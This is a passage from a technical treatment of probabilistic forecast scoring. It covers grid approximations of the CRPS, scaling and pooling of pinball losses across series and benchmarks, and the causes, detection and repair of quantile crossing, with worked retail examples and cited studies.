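The decile score is too high because the grid leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, where the loss is smallest. Dividing the sum by ten instead of nine corrects for this. It is equivalent to adding levels 0 and 1 with zero loss, joining the points with straight lines, and taking the area underneath. The result, 0.556, is 1.5% too low because the expected loss of a correct forecast is concave between the levels, so the straight lines never lie above it. With 99 levels and a divisor of 100, the result is 0.564 and the error almost disappears.

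The shop's exponential distribution gives similar errors. Twice the mean pinball loss over the nine deciles is 5.46 minutes, compared with an exact value of 5. Dividing the sum of the losses by ten instead of nine gives 4.91.

Published scores cannot be corrected by a fixed 9%, because the error depends on the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster always states zero, the true median, for every quantile. Her expected score is 0.798 both on the nine deciles and under the exact CRPS. The correct distribution therefore scores 23% better than the single value on the grid, but 29% better under the exact CRPS. Dividing the sum of the nine decile scores by ten instead of nine would understate the single-value forecast's score by 10% and the correct distribution's by 1.5%. Scoring one model exactly and another on a grid can therefore rank them wrongly.

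Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, tested choices of levels on simulated forecasts whose CRPS they could compute exactly. Their estimator treats M quantiles as M equally likely outcomes and computes the CRPS of that distribution. It was most accurate when the levels were (i − 0.5)/M for i from 1 to M. For ten quantiles, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the third grid in the table. A few tens of quantiles at these levels gave better estimates than several hundred at 1/M, 2/M and so on.

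At these levels, the estimator is exactly twice the mean pinball loss. The distribution's quantile is xᵢ at every level between (i − 1)/M and i/M. For a fixed value, the pinball loss changes linearly with the level, so its average over that range is the loss at the midpoint, (i − 0.5)/M. Therefore, if an analyst gives nine deciles to software that expects simulated outcomes, the software scores the 0.1-quantile as if it were a quantile at level 0.056, and the expected score for the standard normal is 0.573 instead of 0.617.

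Zamo and Naveau found larger problems when a forecasting method could supply only some levels. In one example, they requested 1,002 quantiles of wind speed from a quantile regression forest and got about 100 distinct values on average. In simulations with levels placed at random, they concluded that fewer than about 30 distinct quantiles were too few to estimate the CRPS of a single forecast, and they advised caution even with averages over many forecasts. Nine evenly spaced levels, such as the deciles, give a better estimate than nine random ones, so this threshold does not apply directly to most quantile models.

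### What the grid decides

The choice of grid determines which parts of the distribution affect the score. Like the score of a single quantile, the WIS is proper but not strictly proper for the whole distribution. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a forecast-scoring package, calls the WIS strictly proper. That is correct if the forecast is only the list of quantiles and each true quantile is unique, but not if the forecast is the whole distribution.

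Suppose two forecasters both give the retailer's five quantiles. One spreads the top tenth of probability evenly between 140 and 160 units, and the other spreads it evenly between 140 and 1,000. If demand turns out to be 400, both have a WIS of 282.9. The exact CRPS, which uses the full distributions, is 39 units lower for the second forecaster. An outcome beyond the outermost quantile adds to the WIS, but the WIS does not depend on how the forecaster spread probability there.

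Even the exact CRPS gives the tails little weight. For a correct normal forecast, levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 make up a fifth of the range of levels but only 7% of the expected score. A retailer who cares about extreme weeks needs levels such as 0.95 and 0.99 in the grid, and should look at the losses at those levels separately.

The choice of grid can also change which forecast scores better. Suppose outcomes are standard normal. One forecaster centres her distribution correctly but makes it 1.5 times too wide, and another gets the width right but is always 0.35 too high.

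| Forecast | Levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Nine deciles | Exact CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.564 |
| 1.5 times too wide | 0.536 | 0.645 | 0.592 |
| Always 0.35 too high | 0.531 | 0.655 | 0.599 |

The forecast that is too high scores better than the one that is too wide on a three-level grid, but worse on a nine-level grid. Excess width adds the most loss at the outer levels and none at the median. Two of the three levels in the shorter grid are outer levels, so that grid penalizes excess width more heavily.

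Unequal spacing shifts the emphasis in the same way. Six of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 levels are at or below 0.05 or at or above 0.95, although those regions make up only a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Bracher and colleagues note that this puts slightly more weight on the tails than the CRPS does. The extra tail levels also lower the average because their losses are small, which is why this grid gives 0.503 in the earlier table.

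To approximate the CRPS, an analyst can weight each level by half the distance between its two neighbours, counting 0 and 1 as neighbours of the outermost levels. With these weights, the 23 levels give 0.563. For the retailer's forecast, the weights are 0.125, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.125, and the score rises from 13.9 to 14.1.

Scores on an uneven grid can still rank forecasts much as the CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 influenza forecasting models from the 2016/2017 season and found almost perfect agreement between the WIS on 23 levels and the CRPS. All the models used the same grid, so the grid's error affected them in similar ways.

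### Scaling and pooling over series

Pinball loss has the units of the outcome, so an average over many products depends mostly on those with the largest sales. Bracher and colleagues defend this for epidemics, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and a relative measure treats them alike. But a retailer who sells both bread and televisions, or a benchmark that mixes electricity loads with temperatures, needs some kind of scaling.

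The weighted quantile loss, a common choice in machine learning, is twice the sum of the pinball losses over all series and periods, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. Analysts usually average it over the levels. For the single week in the running example, this gives 13.9/125, or 11%.

The division by demand has to come after the sum over weeks, because dividing each week's loss by that week's demand would reward forecasts that are too low, as the absolute percentage error does. Dividing by total demand over many weeks avoids most of this problem, since one week barely changes the total. Dividing by a quantity known before the forecast, such as average past sales, avoids it completely.

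The M5 competition divided each product's loss by the average size of its past day-to-day changes in sales. Bracher and colleagues describe the result as a scaled weighted interval score (WIS) built from the median and the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals.

A third method divides the model's score by that of a simple baseline, usually a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. A ratio below 1 means the model beats the baseline. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 187 industrial forecasting tasks from nine sources. For each task, it pools the doubled pinball losses at nine deciles over all series and periods and divides by the baseline's score. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, first over the tasks in each source and then over the sources.

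The geometric mean has the advantage that the ratio between two models' means does not depend on the baseline, because the baseline's scores cancel. With the arithmetic mean of ratios, changing the baseline can change the ranking.

The order of these steps can matter as much as the scaling. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units of one product and 10 of another over a test period, and two models have the following total doubled pinball losses.

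| | Model A | Model B | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the large product | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Loss on the small product | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total loss divided by total sales | 5.1% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Average of the two products' percentages | 12.5% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Total loss relative to the baseline's total | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the two products' ratios | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1 |

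Model A wins whenever the shop adds up the losses first, and model B wins whenever it scales each product's losses first. Adding first suits a shop that cares about the number of units it misforecasts, while scaling first suits one that wants a model that works on a typical product.

In IND-Eval, the Mesa del Sol microgrid is one of nine equally weighted sources, but it supplies 58% of the scored pairs of series and forecast window. Two of the models that Haugland and colleagues tested, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, have nearly equal final scores, 0.539 and 0.537, but they score 0.948 and 0.542 on Mesa del Sol. If sources were weighted by their share of the scored pairs, Chronos-2 would score about 0.73 and TiRex-2 about 0.54.

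Pooling over forecast horizons has a similar effect, because errors usually grow with the horizon and the longest horizons can dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues suggest also reporting scores for each horizon separately.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Two papers can report very different values of "quantile loss" or "CRPS" for the same forecasts. The simplest cause is that one includes the factor of 2 and the other doesn't. Bosse uses "pinball loss" as another name for a quantile score that includes it. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Zeus*, train a time-series foundation model with the plain average over nine deciles, without the factor. For the same nine levels, a correct standard normal forecast scores 0.309 by their formula and 0.617 by the one that Haugland and colleagues use.

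The choice of grid causes smaller differences, which are harder to spot because many authors call any grid average a CRPS. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the undoubled pinball losses over the 99 percentiles, which would give the same correct forecast a score of 0.285. Doubling that gives 0.570, which is still not comparable with the 0.617 from nine deciles.

The divisor matters most on short grids. Dividing the sum over nine deciles by ten instead of nine lowers every score by 10%. This does not change the ranking of models scored in the same way, but the 10% difference can easily exceed the gap between two models from different papers.

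Dividing by a baseline's score cancels the factor of 2 and the divisor if the baseline is scored in the same way. The ratio still depends on the quantile grid and the order of averaging, and it also depends on the choice of baseline. On IND-Eval's electricity series, a naive forecast that repeats the latest value has a CRPS 2.5 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. A model that scores 0.55 relative to the seasonal forecast would score about 0.22 relative to the latest-value forecast.

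The baseline also needs quantiles, which can be made in different ways. Haugland and colleagues take them from intervals based on the baseline's past errors. A baseline that repeated a single value at every level would usually score worse and make every model look better by comparison.

Rescoring the models is safer than converting their published scores. If the forecasts and outcomes are available, an analyst can compute every model's pinball losses at the levels the models share, using the same divisor, scale and order of averaging for all of them. If she has only the published averages, she can undo the factor of 2 and the divisor, but she cannot recover the losses at levels that were left out.

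## Quantile crossing: how it arises, how to find it and how to repair it

The pinball loss scores each level separately, so it can score even a forecast whose values are in the wrong order. Suppose the retailer's model swaps two of its values and forecasts 118 units at level 0.5 and 100 at level 0.75. Demand would then be at or below 100 with probability 0.75, but at or below 118 with probability only 0.5, which is impossible. Forecasters call it quantile crossing when a higher level has a lower value than a lower level.

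### How crossing arises

Suppose a shop uses quantile regression to predict weekly demand for another product from the discount it offers. With x as the discount in percent, the fitted median is 10 + 2x units and the fitted 0.9-quantile is 16 + 1.5x. With no discount, the two values are 10 and 16. The lines meet at a discount of 12%, where both equal 34, and at larger discounts the median is above the 0.9-quantile. At 20%, the median is 50 and the 0.9-quantile is 46.

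Each line could fit the past data well, but the two are fitted separately, and nothing in the calculation keeps one above the other. Two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere. Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026), in *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, repeat a point made by Bondell, Reich and Wang in 2010 that linear quantiles stay in order for every possible input only if they are parallel. Parallel lines would mean that a discount shifts the whole distribution of demand without changing its spread. If the shop's past discounts ran from 0 to 10%, its two lines are in order for every week in the data and cross only at a discount the shop has never tried.

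Crossing can also occur within the range of the data. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2006) distinguishes two causes by whether the fitted quantiles would still cross with unlimited data. If they would not, the crossing comes from estimation error and tends to disappear as data accumulate. If the crossing would remain, the model is misspecified, meaning that its formula cannot represent the true quantiles, and more data will not help.

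A caterer's orders illustrate the second cause. A canteen orders exactly 100 meals when it gives one or two days' notice. When it gives no notice, the order is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110. It gives no notice on 45% of occasions, one day on 52.5% and two days on 2.5%. The true 0.9-quantile is 108 with no notice and 100 otherwise, so it is not linear in the number of days' notice, x. With unlimited data, linear quantile regression on x fits a median of 100 and a 0.9-quantile of 107 − 7x. The 0.9-quantile line fits the two common cases fairly well but the rare one badly. At two days' notice it gives 93 meals, which is below the median. The quantiles would not cross if the model had a separate value for each notice period. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy, a formula flexible enough to come close to the true quantiles.

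Estimation error is largest in the tails, where data are sparse. In 200 weeks of sales, only about two exceed the 0.99 quantile. If sales are normally distributed, the estimate of that quantile has a standard error of about 0.26 standard deviations, while the true 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles are only 0.27 standard deviations apart. Without explanatory variables, the two estimates still stay in order because both come from the same sorted list. With explanatory variables, each quantile's fitted line can have a different slope, so the lines can cross. Kohns and Szendrei (2025), in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, note that crossing becomes more likely as analysts add levels and explanatory variables, and that closely spaced levels leave less room between the lines.

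Combining forecasts can create crossing even if every original forecast is in order. Suppose one forecaster states 100 and 118 at levels 0.5 and 0.75, and another states 120 and 130. An average that uses the same weights at both levels is always in order, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) points out. But if an analyst takes the median from the second forecaster and the 0.75 quantile from the first, the combined values are 120 and 118. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) combined 18 models' forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations at 23 levels. A method that learned its weights separately at each level could produce substantial crossing, especially when it changed the weights quickly.

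### What crossing breaks

In the swapped forecast, the probability that demand falls between 100 and 118 is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

An interval has negative width when its two quantiles cross. If a model predicts demand of 110 at level 0.25 and 100 at level 0.75, its 50% interval runs from 110 down to 100. No outcome can lie inside it, so its coverage is zero. The negative width lowers the interval score, but the penalties for missing the interval more than offset this. If demand is 105, it is 5 units below the lower end and 5 above the upper end, and each unit adds 4 to the score, so the score is −10 + 20 + 20 = 30. With the two quantiles in the right order, the score would be 10.

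Crossing also makes it impossible to read off a single probability for some outcomes. If the retailer joins the points of the swapped forecast with straight lines, the line passes through 110 units at levels of about 0.44, 0.61 and 0.79, which gives three different probabilities that demand is at most 110. This matters to schools in the United States that report student growth percentiles. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (Chang, 2025) describes how these are calculated. The method fits 100 quantiles of a pupil's current test score, given earlier scores, to show where the pupil ranks among comparable pupils. If the quantiles cross, one score can match several ranks.

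### Checking for crossing

Comparing neighbouring levels is enough to detect crossing, because if any two values are out of order, at least one neighbouring pair between them is too. Equal values are not a crossing, because the true quantiles at two levels can be equal, as they are for the product that often sells nothing.

The share of forecasts with at least one crossing depends heavily on the number of quantile pairs in each forecast. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of crossing, the chance of at least one crossing would be 4% for a forecast with four pairs and 28% for one with 32. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same quantile grid or also report the share of pairs that cross.

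The size of the violation matters too, since rounding alone can make two nearly equal values cross by a trivial amount. One measure is the largest drop, which is the furthest that any value lies below the highest value at a lower quantile level. In the swapped forecast this is 18 units, about a quarter of the width of the 80% interval. Another measure is the sum of the drops between neighbours. The largest drop between neighbours can understate the violation. For the values 100, 98 and 96 it is only 2, while the largest drop overall is 4.

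Reported crossing rates range from 0% to 100% of forecasts. Chang says that fitting 100 quantile levels separately can produce at least one crossing between neighbouring levels in more than 80% of observations.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, forecast the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of 12 stocks for the next trading day. Traders draw these four prices as a single price bar, or K-line. Quantile crossing occurs when the nine deciles of one price are out of order. Price-bar crossing occurs when, at the same quantile level, the forecast high is below the forecast open or close, or the forecast low is above either of them. For each kind of crossing, Yu and colleagues report the share of test days with at least one violation, averaged over the stocks.

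| Model | Source of the quantiles | Quantile crossing | Price-bar crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on each stock | Direct output | 87.69% | 51.48% |
| TimesFM | Direct output | 1.07% | 52.66% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Direct output | 3.14% | 62.46% |
| Chronos-2 | Direct output | 0.04% | 46.27% |
| TabPFN | Direct output | 0% | 63.18% |
| Chronos | Simulated paths | 0% | 83.09% |
| Moirai | Simulated paths | 0% | 69.00% |
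| Kronos | Simulated paths | 0% | 2.52% |
| Time-MoE | Point forecast and past errors | 0% | 76.12% |

Only the third column concerns the order of quantiles. Quantiles from the last four models cannot cross, because quantiles taken from one set of simulated or past values are always in order. These models can still forecast a high below the close.

The rate of 87.69% is the share of days with at least one crossing among the 32 neighbouring pairs, eight for each price, not the share of pairs that crossed. For the separately trained network, the rate was 100% on six of the 12 stocks, and the lowest was 45%. The large pretrained models crossed far less often.

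Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest a way to test whether sampling noise could explain a crossing. The analyst draws a confidence band around the original quantile estimates, then sorts the estimates. If the sorted estimates leave the band, the model is probably misspecified. The test is cautious, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it. Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the test to the effect of military service in Vietnam on men's later earnings. The sorted estimates stayed inside the band even for the men who had not served, a sample of more than 9,000, so the crossing there was probably estimation error.

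### Why sorting lowers the loss

The simplest repair is to sort the values and assign the smallest to the lowest level, the next smallest to the next level, and so on. This always lowers the equally weighted sum of pinball losses, whatever the outcome. To see why, write the loss as

L(q, y) = τ(y − q) + (q − y)₊

This is the earlier formula rearranged, since (y − q)₊ = (y − q) + (q − y)₊. The sum over all levels is therefore

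Σ L(qᵢ, y) = y Σ τᵢ − Σ τᵢqᵢ + Σ (qᵢ − y)₊

Sorting can change only the middle term, Σ τᵢqᵢ, because the first term does not depend on the forecast and the last does not depend on which level each value belongs to.

Suppose levels α < β have the values a > b. Swapping the values changes their contribution to the middle term from αa + βb to αb + βa, an increase of (β − α)(a − b). The sum of the losses falls by the same amount, whatever the outcome. If a forecast has several crossings, repeatedly swapping neighbouring values that are out of order sorts the list, and every swap lowers the loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves the result this way for any finite grid.

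In the swapped forecast, the levels differ by 0.25 and the values by 18, so sorting lowers the pair's total loss by 0.25 × 18 = 4.5. When demand is 125, that total falls from 0.5 × 7 + 0.75 × 25 = 22.25 to 0.5 × 25 + 0.75 × 7 = 17.75, and the mean pinball loss over the five levels falls from 7.85 to 6.95.

Since the reduction doesn't depend on the outcome, an analyst can compute it on the day the forecast is issued. It also measures the size of a crossing in the same units as the score. An analyst comparing two models should sort both forecasts or neither, and say which. *CRPS Learning* recommends always sorting.

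The same argument holds for the other consistent scores for a quantile if every level uses the same increasing function g. Sorting then lowers the sum by (β − α)(g(a) − g(b)).

The same formula explains why crossing tends to appear at the edges of the data. In quantile regression, the total loss over a data set contains the term −τ times the sum of the fitted values. The other terms either don't depend on the fitted values or depend on them in the same way at every level. Raising τ therefore puts more weight on making this sum large, so the best line at a higher level cannot have a smaller sum. In a linear model, the sum is the number of observations times the fitted value at the average input. Separately fitted lines are therefore never out of order at the average input and cross only at some distance from it.

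### Unequal weights

The guarantee can fail if the levels have different weights. Let the weights be w(α) and w(β). Swapping the crossed pair lowers the weighted loss by

(a − b)(βw(β) − αw(α)) if the outcome is above both values, and by

(a − b)((1 − α)w(α) − (1 − β)w(β)) if it is below both.

For outcomes between the two values, the reduction in loss changes linearly from one amount to the other. Sorting is therefore safe for every outcome only if neither amount is negative. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* derives an equivalent condition and proves that when it fails, sorting raises the loss in at least one case.

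For levels 0.5 and 0.75, the condition holds if the median's weight is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the weight on the 0.75 level. If the retailer gives the median three times the weight, sorting raises the pair's loss at an outcome of 125 from 29.25 to 42.75, because it moves 118, the value closer to the outcome, from the median to the less heavily weighted 0.75 level. At an outcome of 80, sorting lowers the loss from 62 to 39.5.

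Ordinary weights can break the guarantee. The weights that bring the retailer's uneven grid closer to the CRPS are 0.125, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.125. Suppose the forecast is 85 at level 0.1 and 70 at level 0.25, and demand is 60. Sorting raises the pair's weighted loss from 4.31 to 4.88, because it moves the larger error to the level with the larger weight. With these weights, only crossings that involve one of the two outermost levels can break the guarantee.

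A crossed forecast is still worth sorting when the quantile levels have unequal weights. If the sorted values are the true quantiles, each has the lowest expected loss at its own level, so sorting lowers the expected total loss whatever the weights. With unequal weights, though, sorting can raise the total loss for some individual outcomes.

### Sorting or pooling

Another repair, called isotonic regression or isotonic projection, replaces the forecast with the ordered list closest to it in squared distance. The pool adjacent violators algorithm finds this list by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order until none remain. It turns 118 and 100 into 109 and 109. If the next value were 97, which is below 109, the algorithm would average all three original values and return 105 for each.

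*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* proves that pooling also lowers the equally weighted loss at every outcome. But the size of the reduction now depends on the outcome, as the losses for the retailer's crossed pair show.

| Demand | As issued (118, 100) | Sorted (100, 118) | Pooled (109, 109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 19.5 | 21.75 |
| 109 | 11.25 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 125 | 22.25 | 17.75 | 20 |

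When demand is outside the range from 100 to 118, pooling improves the score half as much as sorting does. Inside that range, pooling can do much better. For this pair, pooling scores better than sorting if demand is between 102.25 and 115.75, and worse outside that range.

The better repair therefore depends on how far apart the true quantiles are. If they are 100 and 118, sorting recovers them exactly and pooling misses each by 9 units. If they are 108 and 110, pooling misses each by 1 unit and sorting by 8. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that quantile functions are usually steep, which favours sorting. Pooling also creates a flat stretch in the quantile function. Forecasting 109 at both levels means that demand is exactly 109 with a probability of at least 0.25, which is rarely plausible and is a problem if a density is needed.

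A third way to restore the order is a running maximum, which replaces each value with the highest value at that level or any lower one, but it can increase the pinball loss. For example, it turns 118 and 100 into 118 and 118, which raises the pair's loss from 24 to 28.5 if demand is 80.

In the price-bar study, the choice of repair hardly mattered for accuracy. The separately trained network had a mean pinball loss of 6.66 before repair, 6.56 after either pooling or sorting, and 6.57 after a running maximum. The losses after repair also reflect fixing price-bar crossing, so the effect of ordering the quantiles alone is unknown. Yu and colleagues prefer pooling because it changed the original forecasts less, by 0.91 price units on average compared with 1.60 for sorting.

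Pooling has a clearer advantage over sorting when an algorithm adjusts the quantiles after each outcome. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) studies a method that shifts each quantile estimate up or down depending on whether the last outcome exceeded it, then pools any values that cross. The paper proves that the method is not calibrated in general if sorting replaces pooling. In the counterexample, sorting leaves a gap between the published values, and feedback from the outcomes then drives the hidden, unsorted values further and further apart.

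Google's code for TimesFM 2.5 has an optional setting, `fix_quantile_crossing`, that repairs crossing by putting the deciles in order. Hugging Face's *TimesFM 2.5* (2026), the documentation for another implementation of the model, lists no such setting, so users of that version should check the output and sort it themselves.

### Do repaired quantiles come closer to the truth?

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting a set of estimated quantiles never moves them further from the true ones. This holds whether the distance is the largest error or the average over the levels of the absolute error, its square or any higher power. It also holds for any sample size and any estimation method.

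Suppose the crossed values are 118 and 100 and the true quantiles are 60 and 70. The absolute errors are 58 and 30 before sorting and 40 and 48 afterwards. Sorting leaves their sum at 88 but reduces the sum of their squares from 4,264 to 3,904, so the forecast is slightly better, though still very poor.

The guarantee covers the levels together, but a single level can get worse. If the true quantiles at levels 0.5 and 0.75 are 115 and 120, sorting the original predictions of 118 and 100 raises the median's error from 3 to 15 units and lowers the error at level 0.75 from 20 to 2. A shop that uses only the median would have done better with the unsorted value.

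Chernozhukov and colleagues tested sorting and pooling on 5,000 simulated samples that resembled the data on veterans' earnings. For the veterans' quantiles, sorting reduced the average absolute error by 3% and the largest error by 14%, while pooling reduced them by 2% and 13%. For the much larger group of non-veterans, neither repair changed the quantiles' errors by more than 2%. Sorting's lead over pooling was larger in estimates of the distribution function, at up to 4 percentage points. Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that if the limiting quantiles are in order, sorting doesn't change the estimates' large-sample behaviour, so the usual confidence intervals still apply.

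Sorting does little to correct a misspecified model. For the canteen that gives two days' notice, the fitted median is 100 and the fitted 0.9-quantile is 93, but both true values are 100. Sorting swaps the fitted values, which corrects the 0.9-quantile but makes the median wrong. The sum of the losses falls from 6.3 to 3.5, whereas the flexible model would have a loss of zero.

Two studies of econometric forecasts seem to disagree about how much sorting crossed quantiles helps. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) found that sorting improved the forecasts of almost all the methods it compared. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) found little improvement for traditional quantile regressions, which lacked the dependence on past quantiles that the best models had. It concluded that correcting a crossing helps only if the model is not misspecified. That is too strong, because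 sorting lowers the equally weighted loss of any crossed forecast. But for two crossed quantiles, the reduction is the gap between their levels times the gap between their forecast values, which can be tiny compared with the loss from a missing variable.

### Preventing crossing

Analysts can also build the order into the model. The classical method, from Bondell, Reich and Wang, fits all the levels at once by minimising the total pinball loss, subject to the constraint that each level's value is no higher than the next level's at every input in a chosen set. In the discount example, the shop could require order at discounts of 0 and 20%, and straight lines would then stay in order between them.

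The constraints apply only at the chosen inputs, usually those in the training data. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* notes that quantiles can still cross at a new input, whereas sorting prevents crossings at every input. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* makes the same point about forecasts and tightens the constraint so that it also applies outside the sample.

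Joint fitting also takes more computation. For 70,000 pupils, 100 levels and ten coefficients per level, Chang counts 1,000 coefficients and nearly 7 million constraints. In the worst case, standard solvers' running time grows with the cube of the number of pupils. Chang replaces the constraints with penalties that grow until the violations almost vanish. This method takes five to ten minutes for a data set of this size.

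Chang tested this method on simulated test scores with known quantiles. Over 20 simulations, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 3.56 points for the joint fit, about three times the 1.12 points for separate fits that Chang then sorted. Chang considers the difference negligible because the tests have a measurement error of 10 to 15 points. Approximations in the fitting procedure, such as a smoothed pinball loss, are a more likely cause of the larger error than the constraint, because the true quantiles in the simulation are in order and satisfy it. Kohns and Szendrei cite the opposite result from Bondell, Reich and Wang, that joint fitting can improve the estimate of even a single quantile.

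Ando and colleagues keep the quantiles in order by rewriting the inputs as weights in an average. If the only input is a discount between 0% and 20%, the forecast at 5% is three quarters of the forecast at 0% plus one quarter of the forecast at 20%. If the quantiles are in order at both ends, they are in order at every discount in between. With several inputs, the ends become the corners of a simplex, a generalised triangle that must contain all the data. The corners can lie far outside the data. In the paper's convenient choice of corners for ten inputs, some lie above an input's minimum by ten times its range. A few extreme observations make the simplex larger still. The method has to assume that the true quantiles are in order even at these corners, and Ando and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do not usually need this assumption.

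Shrinkage, a softer method, penalises differences between the coefficients of neighbouring levels, which brings the lines closer to parallel. In the discount example, the lines are 3.5 units apart at a discount of 5% and their slopes differ by 0.5, so they meet 7 percentage points above 5%, at 12%. If shrinkage leaves the 3.5-unit gap unchanged but reduces the difference in slopes to 0.1, the lines meet 35 percentage points above 5%, at 40%.

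Kohns and Szendrei do this with a Bayesian model, in which a prior distribution favours small changes from one quantile level to the next and the data determine how strongly. They report better estimates and forecasts than competing methods in simulations and on euro-area economic data. The prior makes crossing less likely but does not rule it out. However, if a discount widens the spread of demand, strong shrinkage will understate that effect.

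*Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (Huber, Poon and Zhu, 2026) applies a similar idea to economic growth in 33 countries. The model pulls each country's quantiles towards a common set that is always in order, and the paper proves that crossing becomes arbitrarily unlikely as the countries' deviations from that set shrink. Its forecasts of the lower tail of growth had about 34% lower loss than forecasts from separate regressions for each country. But the model also shares information between countries and includes a common effect for each period, so the study does not show how much of the gain comes from avoiding crossing.

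A neural network can guarantee that its quantiles are in order by outputting the lowest quantile and then a positive step up to each of the next ones. For the retailer's forecast, it would output 70 and steps of 15, 15, 18 and 22. Park and colleagues used this approach for time-series forecasts in 2022. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict patients' survival times. The function ln(1 + exp(u)) turns any raw output u into a positive step, so −3 becomes 0.05. The steps are on the logarithmic scale, so the model adds them up and then converts the results to times.

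The cost is that each value depends on those before it. If the lowest quantile is 10 units too high, all the others are too high as well unless the steps compensate. Measured effects on accuracy differ:

| Study | Comparison | Result for the network with positive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Other survival models, in 27 simulated settings and six patient data sets | Lower pinball loss when the distribution was asymmetric |
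| *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties* | Networks that output quantiles directly, on three synthetic data sets | Predicted distributions tended to be worse |
| Yu and colleagues | The same network with direct outputs, on 12 stocks | Mean pinball loss of 6.96 instead of 6.66 |

Huang and colleagues also changed the rest of the network, so their gain may not come from the output layer. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it trained 100 networks of each kind from different random starting points.

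The 4.5% increase that Yu and colleagues found is less reliable. They retrained the network with settings chosen for direct outputs, which puts the positive steps at a disadvantage. They also averaged losses in each stock's own currency units. The London Stock Exchange Group, whose shares trade at thousands of pence, accounts for about two thirds of the average loss of the repaired forecasts, so the comparison depends largely on one stock.

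These results favour a network that outputs the quantiles directly and sorts them at the end, unless the analyst has tested positive steps between quantiles on the data in question. A model that outputs the whole quantile function is a more flexible alternative, discussed in a later section.

### Ordered is not calibrated

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Sorting the predicted quantiles doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't change how many of them are at or above any given outcome. The average coverage over all the levels is therefore the same before and after sorting. If a model's nine deciles cover 40% of outcomes on average instead of 50%, the sorted deciles also cover 40% on average.

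The price-bar study shows how weak the connection between quantile crossing and calibration can be. Yu and colleagues measured the average gap between each quantile level and the share of outcomes at or below its forecast. Kronos had no quantile crossing but had the largest gap of the nine models, 7.6 percentage points. TimesFM 2.5 had crossings on 3% of days and a gap of 2.3 points. For the separately trained network, the repairs reduced the share of days with a crossing from 88% to zero but reduced the gap only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. On Volkswagen's shares, the gap rose from 10.9 to 11.2 points.

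## Why a finite set of quantiles has no log-likelihood

A finite set of quantiles has no log score, even if the quantiles are correctly ordered and well calibrated, because the log score depends on the density at the outcome, which the quantiles do not specify. Reporting a log-likelihood for a quantile model therefore requires an additional assumption about the density.

### Many densities with the same quantiles

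A demand of 125 units falls between the retailer's 0.75 quantile, 118, and her 0.9 quantile, 140. The forecast puts a probability of 0.15 on this interval but doesn't specify how that probability is spread within it. Here are three possibilities.

| Spread of the 0.15 between 118 and 140 | Density at 125 | Log score | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0068 | 4.99 | 6.95 |
| 0.14 between 124 and 126, and 0.01 over the rest | 0.07 | 2.66 | 6.95 |
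| 0.0002 between 124 and 126, and 0.1498 over the rest | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 6.95 |

All three densities have the same five quantiles, so they have the same pinball loss at each of those levels. But at 125, the largest of the three densities is 700 times the smallest.

The log score could also be any other number. For any positive number d, a density can equal d in a window around 125 narrow enough to hold less than 0.15 of the probability, with the rest of the 0.15 spread over the remainder of the interval. If the density at 125 is zero, the log score is infinite. No formula can give 4.99, 2.66 and 9.21 for the same five quantiles and the same outcome, so the log score of a quantile forecast is undefined.

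Perez-Diaz and colleagues state as a general proposition that a finite set of quantiles constrains a distribution, but infinitely many distributions match it. Bayesian statisticians met the same problem earlier, because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood. *Bayesian empirical likelihood for quantile regression* (2012) calls this problem the main difficulty in applying Bayesian methods to a model of one or a few quantile levels.

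Adding more quantiles does not remove the problem. Suppose the retailer also states that her 0.79 quantile is 124 and her 0.8 quantile is 126. The average density between those values is then 0.005 per unit, but the density at 125 can still be any nonnegative number. If the density is continuous, it equals its average somewhere in the interval, but the quantiles do not show where. Even in a narrow interval, the average approximates the density at 125 only if we also assume that the density cannot change quickly.

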